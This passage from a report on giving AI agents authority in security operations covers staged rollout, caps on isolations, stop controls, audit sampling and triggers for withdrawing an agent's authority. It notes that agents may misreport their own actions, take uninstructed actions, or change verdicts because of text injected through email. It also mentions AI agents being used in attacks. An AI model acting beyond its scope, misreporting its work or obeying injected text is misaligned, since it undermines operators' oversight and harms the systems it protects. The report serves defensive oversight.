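Other surveys, also from companies that sell security products or services, give lower figures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* reports an October study by Flashpoint in which 25% of security teams actively used agents for defence and another 20% were running closed pilots. Darktrace found that 14% let AI take some remediation actions independently. Executives were more likely than other staff to believe their AI had that much freedom, which suggests that some leaders in such surveys don't know what their agents can do.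 In Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, 30% ran low-risk actions automatically, 13% extended this to medium-risk actions, and nobody allowed full unsupervised autonomy. The same practice may well be labelled "high autonomy" in one survey and "automatic low-risk actions" in another.

The Strike48 respondents' conditions for trusting an autonomous agent are more useful than the adoption figures. The most common conditions were proven accuracy in their own environment over time (57%), a full audit trail (53%), technical limits that the agent can't exceed (46%), a precisely defined scope (44%) and a reliable way to undo any action (40%). These closely match the contents of a decision file. The survey doesn't show how many respondents have such evidence, and there is reason to doubt that most do. Foresite's *As Enterprises Rush to Autonomous Security* (2026), a supplier's press release,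 cites the analyst firm Omdia's finding that only 25% of organisations formally assess every investment in agents.

### A limited start

Even a good file describes what the agent proposed while people made the decisions. The first weeks of operational use should therefore limit the damage if the file is wrong. For laptops, the owners might approve the following:

| Limit | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
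| Few machines | 200 laptops in offices with on-site support | Keeps mistakes close to people who can fix them |
| Capped actions | At most 4 isolations an hour | Stops a repeated error from spreading |
| Automatic expiry | Authority ends after 30 days unless the owner renews it | Makes somebody look at the results |
| Stop control | Any duty analyst can revoke the agent's credentials | Ends the agent's access without a meeting |

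Software has to enforce the cap, because agent failures may unfold faster than responders can react. Participants in a workshop run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned of this, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. An agent that isolates one laptop every ten seconds would cut off 120 in the twenty minutes it might take an analyst to notice and intervene, compared with four under the cap.

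The cap can also help an attacker. If ransomware reaches 40 laptops at once, the agent has to stop after isolating four. An intruder could also trigger four isolations before starting the real attack. Reaching the cap should therefore page someone who can raise it, and the remaining isolation requests should go to the front of the analysts' queue.

The agent's permission to act expires unless the owner sees the month's results and renews it, whereas permissions usually last until somebody remembers to remove them. If nobody renews it, the agent goes back to making recommendations.

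The team should rehearse the stop control and time it. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) lists the time it takes to revoke an agent's access among the measures that security teams could track. The rehearsal should also check that laptops the agent has isolated stay isolated when it stops, since some of them may be compromised. It should also check that somebody can take over the agent's work at once, which a night shift of one analyst may not manage.

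The audit needs more than the agent's own report of what it did. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga advises treating that report as a claim and relying on the log of the system that received the agent's request. When the agent isolates a laptop, that log is the EDR's record of isolations. The agent should not have permission to change it.

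### Auditing after release

Wrongful isolations are easy to count because employees complain. Dismissals need a continuing audit, and a clean random sample is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the agent closes 10,000 alerts a month and a reviewer checks 300 at random without finding a missed attack. By the 3/n rule, up to 1% of the closed alerts, or about 100 a month, could still be attacks. If one alert in 200 is an attack, 10,000 alerts would include only about 50 attacks, so the clean sample doesn't rule out that the agent missed all of them.

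Lowering the upper bound to 10 missed attacks a month would take about 2,600 checks a month. At 15 minutes each, that is 650 hours, or roughly four full-time reviewers. Combining results across months requires fewer checks each month. A year of 300 clean checks a month gives 3,600 checks, which lowers the upper bound to about 0.08%, or eight missed attacks a month. But this only works if the agent and the attacks stay much the same all year.

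A random sample is therefore best at detecting a large failure, such as an agent that has started closing every alert from one source. To find rarer misses, the team can add simulated attacks every month, recheck dismissals that followed empty searches, and trace each confirmed incident back to any earlier alert that the agent closed. UnderDefense recommends quarterly accuracy audits in its implementation guide, but that seems too slow for dismissals, because an agent with a new fault could close 30,000 alerts before the next audit.

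### When the agent returns to advisory use

The team should write the grounds for withdrawal into the file before release, because afterwards people will depend on the agent and find reasons to keep it running.

| Trigger | Example | Before authority returns |
|---|---|---|
| Serious miss | A closed alert turns out to be the start of an intrusion | Find the cause, search for similar closed alerts, and repeat the replay with new cases of that kind |
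| Serious near miss | The permission system blocks a request to isolate a payment server | Explain the request and test the block again |
| Drift | The number of high-scoring alerts doubles, or wrongful isolations reach 4 in the last 100 | Identify the change and refit the scores on recent cases |
| New or missing log source | An update renames a field, and searches return nothing | Confirm that known events appear in searches, then repeat the replay |
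| Changed model, prompt or tool | The supplier replaces the model | Revalidate every class that uses it |
| Manipulation | Text in an email changes the agent's verdict | Remove the route and test variants of the text |

One missed attack in the random audit is a serious result, because if the reviewer checks 300 of the month's 10,000 closed alerts, each miss found represents about 33 in the full set. A single wrongful isolation is weaker grounds for withdrawing authority. An agent whose true rate of wrongful isolations is 1% has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 isolations, so a team that withdrew authority after one mistake would soon suspend a good agent. A threshold of four in 100 works fairly well, since this agent has only about a 2% chance of reaching it, compared with 74% for an agent whose true rate is 5%. A mistake with severe consequences should still be enough on its own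 to withdraw authority.

Near misses deserve attention because they reveal a fault before it does harm. In October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions. The agencies define a near miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that they can also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

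The same document classifies an action that an attacker induces through hidden instructions as "instructed", so it doesn't count as an incident of this kind. That distinction may help a developer find out whether a model departed from its task on its own. A SOC should withdraw authority in both cases, because the wrong machine is offline either way and the attacker can try again.

Withdrawing an agent from operational use should be easier than promoting it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Both software and duty analysts can therefore suspend the agent, but only the owner should restore its authority. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes another check from the October document, confirming that the problem is contained before agents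 resume work.

If a fault affects only one class of action, the team need only suspend that class. A broken connection to the EDR may affect only isolation, but a missing login log or a new model affects every class that relies on it. Products respond differently to missing data, and an article by the supplier Exaforce in Help Net Security advises buyers to ask whether the system pauses or carries on. For containment, it should pause and call an analyst.

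### Models that change before validation ends

UnderDefense (2026) estimates 12 to 16 weeks from the first assessment to supervised autonomy, and a parallel run that collects 300 real attacks usually takes longer. New models arrive faster than that. Studies from 2026 alone tested Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 5, so a team that restarted validation with each release might never finish.

A SOC could keep the old version of the model, if the supplier allows customers to stay on one. The existing evidence would then still apply, but suppliers eventually retire old models, and the SOC may not want to rely on one against attackers who use newer models. Accepting every upgrade without testing it is even riskier. A newer model is usually more capable overall, but the earlier replay tests include a case where a newer version planned recovery worse than its predecessor. Models also differ in how readily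 they isolate machines, so a threshold chosen for one may be far too low for another.

A workable compromise is to leave the old version authorised to act while the new one runs in shadow mode. The team replays the same recorded attacks through both and examines each case on which they differ, because totals can hide important changes. If both versions miss 6 of 300 attacks, the new one may have started missing attacks that use stolen administrator accounts while catching six harmless-looking scans that the old one missed.

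The amount of retesting can depend on the change. After editing the agent's instructions, the team might repeat the full replay overnight, including some attacks that nobody used when writing the edit. A new model also needs newly fitted confidence scores and a shorter parallel run on live alerts. A tool that lets the agent take a new kind of action creates a new action class, with its own file. If the supplier retires the old model before the new one passes, the agent returns to advisory use.

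The rollback rehearsal, permission limits, hourly cap, stop control and recorded attacks from the original work remain useful because they don't depend on which model is running. The shorter live run can't establish a low miss rate by itself, so the owner has to accept evidence that now relies more on replay, which is easier when the agent has strong external limits.

Suppliers may also change a model without telling customers. A team can detect some of these changes by running the same 50 recorded cases every day. If more verdicts change than usually do between runs, the team should treat the agent as a new version until the supplier explains the difference.

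### The objection that attackers won't wait

Many practitioners think months of validation are themselves dangerous, and attacks have clearly become faster. The average time an intruder took to move to a second machine fell from 1 hour 58 minutes in CrowdStrike's 2018 report to 29 minutes in its 2026 report. Columbus quotes a CrowdStrike executive as saying that AI agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with dozens for a person. In July 2026 an agent took 12 minutes and 42 seconds to complete a full attack on a decoy system run by Amazon. Microsoft's annual report, described in Coker's *Microsoft* (2026), concludes that AI has cut the time needed to find passwords, spread between machines and steal data from days to minutes, without introducing new methods.

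AI agents can also speed up defence. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* reports that the security company ReliaQuest contained threats in an average of four minutes with AI agents, compared with 16 hours for manual response. ReliaQuest sells this kind of automation, and the article doesn't report how many of the rapid containments were wrongful. But the gap is so large that the agents would probably still be faster in a fairer comparison.

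Without an agent, alerts may also get less attention than a careful analyst would give them. In a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells investigation agents, 55% of alerts were never investigated or validated, according to ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*.

These are good arguments for speed where mistakes cost little. In the earlier threshold example, each delayed response on a laptop cost $2,000 and each wrongful isolation cost $500. The agent in the worked decision proposes about 25 isolations a month, so extending the trial by three months to get a tighter bound would cost about $150,000 in delayed responses. Acting at once over the same period would cost only about $1,100 in disruption, even if 3% of the isolations were wrongful. The team should therefore release the agent for laptops as soon as it meets the pass mark.

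For a payment server, where a wrongful isolation costs $200,000 and a delay $20,000, the same calculation instead favours waiting. If 22% of isolations might be wrongful, acting at once could cost an average of $44,000 per case in disruption and save at most $15,600 in delay. Granting authority one action class at a time lets the team move quickly on laptops without taking this risk on servers. Agents with read-only access, such as Dropzone AI's, can also start investigating neglected alerts straight away.

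This approach still leaves some attacks without a fast response. In September 2026 attackers took full control of a ticketing system at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a nonprofit run by volunteers, and AI agents carried out the rest of the attack. Columbus reports that detection took 19 minutes, the first response 19 hours, and containment another nine hours. Most of the delay came while volunteers planned a response and gathered in person. Authority to isolate laptops wouldn't have helped, because the attackers had entered through a server.

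While analysts try to reach someone who can approve isolating such a server, the agent could take milder steps. Bugal suggests stopping a suspicious process from reaching other systems, or preventing a user from opening further sessions. The team can treat each of these as its own action class and validate it long before trusting the agent to shut down the server.
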